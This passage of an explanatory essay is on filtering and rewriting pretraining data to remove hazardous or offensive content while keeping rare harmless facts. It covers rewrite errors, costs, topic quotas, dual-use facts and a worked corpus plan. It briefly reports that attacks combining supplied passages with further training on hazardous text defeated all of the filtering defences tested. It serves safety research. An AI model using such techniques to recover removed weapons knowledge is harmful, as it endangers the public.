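The detector removed every name. The rewriter could use context to tell public names from private ones, and it preserved about four fifths of the models' accuracy on public facts.

Jiang and colleagues also rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously offensive section of the website 4chan. The average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, and a model trained on the result correctly answered 92% of questions about facts in the original messages. That figure probably overstates how well the method preserves facts, because the model that rewrote the messages also extracted the facts for the quiz, following the same set of instructions. Any fact it overlooked would be missing from both the rewritten messages and the questions.

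*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) measured the errors models made when rewriting accounts of patients' symptoms. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts from accounts in a clinical voice, but 84% and 81% from accounts in two distinctive patient voices. Among rewrites of the patient voices, 34% added an age that the original did not give, and half of these ages were wrong by about eight years or more. Filters are often biased against unusual styles of writing, and rewriting may not fully correct this.

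Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, told a model not to invent anything when it rewrote French medical web pages. In an audit of 501 pairs, 9.0% of the rewrites still contained invented facts, and 3.6% changed relations between clinical facts. In one printed example, "tubes everywhere" in a baby's story became intubation and intravenous lines. That is a reasonable guess, but those details are not in the source. Such errors matter most for rare facts, because a model has few other documents that could correct them.

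Errors also build up if each round rewrites the previous round's output. If every pass keeps 84% of the facts and its losses are independent, about 42% remain after five passes. Rewriting from the archived original each time keeps the figure at 84%.

#### The cost of rewriting

Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset takes at most about a third of the computation needed to train on it. The developer needs to rewrite the data only once and can reuse the result, and a small model may be enough to do it. In their tests of removing personal details, a small model trained on 10,000 examples did better than a much larger one.

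Huang and colleagues used about 4,940 H100 hours to rewrite roughly 14 million documents. At that rate, rewriting all 35 million documents that the keyword list removed in O'Brien and colleagues' first training stage would take about 12,000 H100 hours, nearly as many as training the model took. It makes more sense to rewrite only documents that contain something worth saving. Huang and colleagues similarly had the model first check whether a page had enough medical content.

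Masking flagged tokens avoids the cost and errors of rewriting. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes adding 212 million tokens of toxic Reddit posts to a model's training data and masking the toxic words. The model still reads those words, which is more concerning when the text contains dangerous instructions.

### Fresh text and topic quotas

Fresh text can restore facts lost to drift if it includes documents that state them. By the 3/*p* rule for sampling, a random batch needs about 30,000 documents to have a 95% chance of including a fact stated in one real document in 10,000. The table compares this with sampling from a topic that makes up 1% of all text and contains every document that states the fact.

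| Goal, with a 95% chance of success | Random documents | Documents on the topic |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one copy of the fact | 30,000 | 300 |
| At least three copies | 63,000 | 630 |
| At least one copy of each of 1,000 such facts | 99,000 | 980 |
| At least one copy after a filter removes 90% of carriers | 300,000 | 3,000 |

Targeting reduces the amount of text added to the corpus, but not necessarily the work of finding it. A developer who screens random web pages for the topic still has to check about 30,000 to find 300. The search is much shorter if specialist sites, journals or local archives have already collected the right documents.

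A fact that appears in one document in 10,000 is fairly common in a large corpus, since it would be in 41,000 of 410 million documents. Protecting a fact that appears in only three of them would take a random batch of about 410 million documents, as large as the corpus itself. Random fresh text therefore doesn't protect the rarest facts, and preserving those takes an archive or a deliberate search.

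Quotas can protect rare topics when the developer keeps only part of the available text. Suppose a topic has 200 documents, three of which state a particular fact. If the developer randomly keeps 10% of the documents, the fact has a 27% chance of surviving. A quota that keeps at least 100 of the topic's documents raises this to 88%. Applying the same quota to 10,000 topics of this size would add 800,000 documents, about 2% of a corpus of 41 million.

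The quota should count independent sources, because a hundred reprints of one article could fill it with the same information. Topics also need to be narrow, since a quota for "infectious disease" might fill up with pages on influenza and leave out a parasite found in a single river valley. To meet a quota, a developer may have to accept pages that a quality filter scored poorly, so someone should check that they are not spam. Within a training loop, selecting text by several reward functions can also help keep rare content, but only content that at least one of the functions scores highly.

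### Facts that are both useful and dangerous

These remedies assume that the developer can separate harmless facts from hazardous ones, but some facts are both useful and hazardous. For example, knowing which changes help a virus evade a vaccine is useful both to people who update vaccines and to anyone trying to defeat them, and no rewriter can keep the first use while removing the second.

Restoring harmless data related to the removed material can also help a model infer what is missing. Maiwald and colleagues measured how closely their models' rankings of mutation effects matched laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, and by 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from training. The filtered models thus gained about 36% as much, although the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). They evidently learned something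 about viral proteins from non-viral ones.

Filtering still had a larger effect on bigger models, because unfiltered models improved faster with size. It also barely affected predictions about non-viral proteins. A broad filter loses little useful knowledge in that setting, because knowledge of the retained subject depends little on the removed data.

Filtering loses more useful knowledge when the filtered subject overlaps with one worth keeping, as medicine does with biology. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents and also tried occasional training steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting some of them. In their largest model, adding these steps increased the damage to medicine from 1.27 to 4.09, but the damage to biology only from 0.44 to 0.59. This suggests that a developer who needs stronger protection may do less collateral damage by adding such steps than by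 widening the filter, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test the steps with a narrower filter.

Filters also work best against dangerous facts that are rare. A filter that catches 90% of the documents that contain dangerous facts has a 90% chance of eliminating a fact that appears in one document, but only a 12% chance of eliminating one that appears in 20.

### Deciding which way to err

The main reasons to remove doubtful documents are that the harm could be severe and hard to reverse. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. A missing harmless fact is easier to replace, because a user can give the model a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and the same should be true of harmless facts.

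That result also weakens the case for removal, since an attacker can supply documents too. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined supplied passages with further training on hazardous text. Filtering makes misuse harder, but its benefit is smaller when attackers can find the missing information elsewhere. To replace a harmless fact, someone must know that it is missing and where to find it, which is least likely for obscure facts.

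Removing too much text can make some behaviour less safe, as it did when Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both sets of results. A tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't require precise information, so a model can acquire it from many kinds of text and may need examples to learn to avoid it. Detailed technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model that isn't trained on them is much less likely to have it. This explanation favours removing weapons instructions and rewriting most offensive text.

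When a developer keeps too much data, the people harmed are the victims of an attack, who had no say in the decision. Removing too much harms people who need unusual information, such as a patient with a rare infection, a scientist whose work is close to the hazardous subject, or a speaker of a dialect that the filter tends to remove. They may get a confident wrong answer and never learn that a filter was involved. The developer sees little of either harm in ordinary test scores.

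The risk of helping someone build a mass-casualty weapon justifies a filter that wrongly removes a lot of harmless text, especially for models whose parameters anyone can download. That risk does not justify a strict filter for swearing or poor style. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also keep more of the data, because it can monitor use and withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge. Another technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developer can then produce one model with those parameters for trusted users and one without them for everyone else.

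### A plan for one corpus

Suppose a developer has 410 million web documents, wants to release a model openly and expects to rebuild the corpus five times. A filter for dangerous biology removes 4% of the documents, and a review finds useful, harmless passages in 15% of those removed. The amounts below combine these invented rates with costs measured by O'Brien and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues.

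| Action | Amount | Approximate cost |
|---|---:|---|
| Archive every document that is legal and safe to keep | 410 million documents | 2 terabytes, plus security |
| Score the whole archive | 410 million documents | 2,900 chip-hours, less in later rounds |
| Remove documents above the threshold | 16.4 million documents | Included in scoring |
| Rewrite removed documents that have useful passages | 2.5 million documents | 900 chip-hours |
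| Fill the remaining gap with nearby harmless text | 13.9 million documents | Search and review |

Before filtering, the developer lists several thousand facts from random documents, with extra ones from subjects close to the hazard, and records how many documents contain each one. The developer tries several thresholds on small models and chooses one based on the hazard scores and how many listed facts disappear. The developer then runs every rewrite through the filter again, and reviewers compare a sample with the originals. The developer sets a quota for any topic that has lost more than a fifth of its listed facts and fills it from independent sources with low hazard scores.

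For a harmless fact with three carriers close to the hazard, each with a 90% chance of removal, the steps work as follows.

| Method | Chance that the fact is absent in the fifth round |
|---|---:|
| Five independent filters in sequence | Over 99.9% |
| One filter applied to the archive | 73% |
| Archive and rewriting | 14% |
| Archive, rewriting and one new carrier on a safer subject | 1.4% |

The third row shows the result if the developer rewrites every removed carrier, 84% of rewrites keep the fact, and half of the rewrites pass the filter. The last row adds a document that the filter removes only 10% of the time. These figures are optimistic because a rewriter and a filter will often fail on the same kinds of document, and a single surviving copy may be too little for a model to learn from.

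The developer also sets a limit on hazard scores before adding anything back. If a small model trained with the rewrites and replacements exceeds that limit, the developer removes the added documents closest to the hazard and tests again. Documents whose useful facts are themselves dangerous stay out of the open model's training data. The developer can keep them in a restricted database for vetted researchers, or delete them if it can't secure the database.
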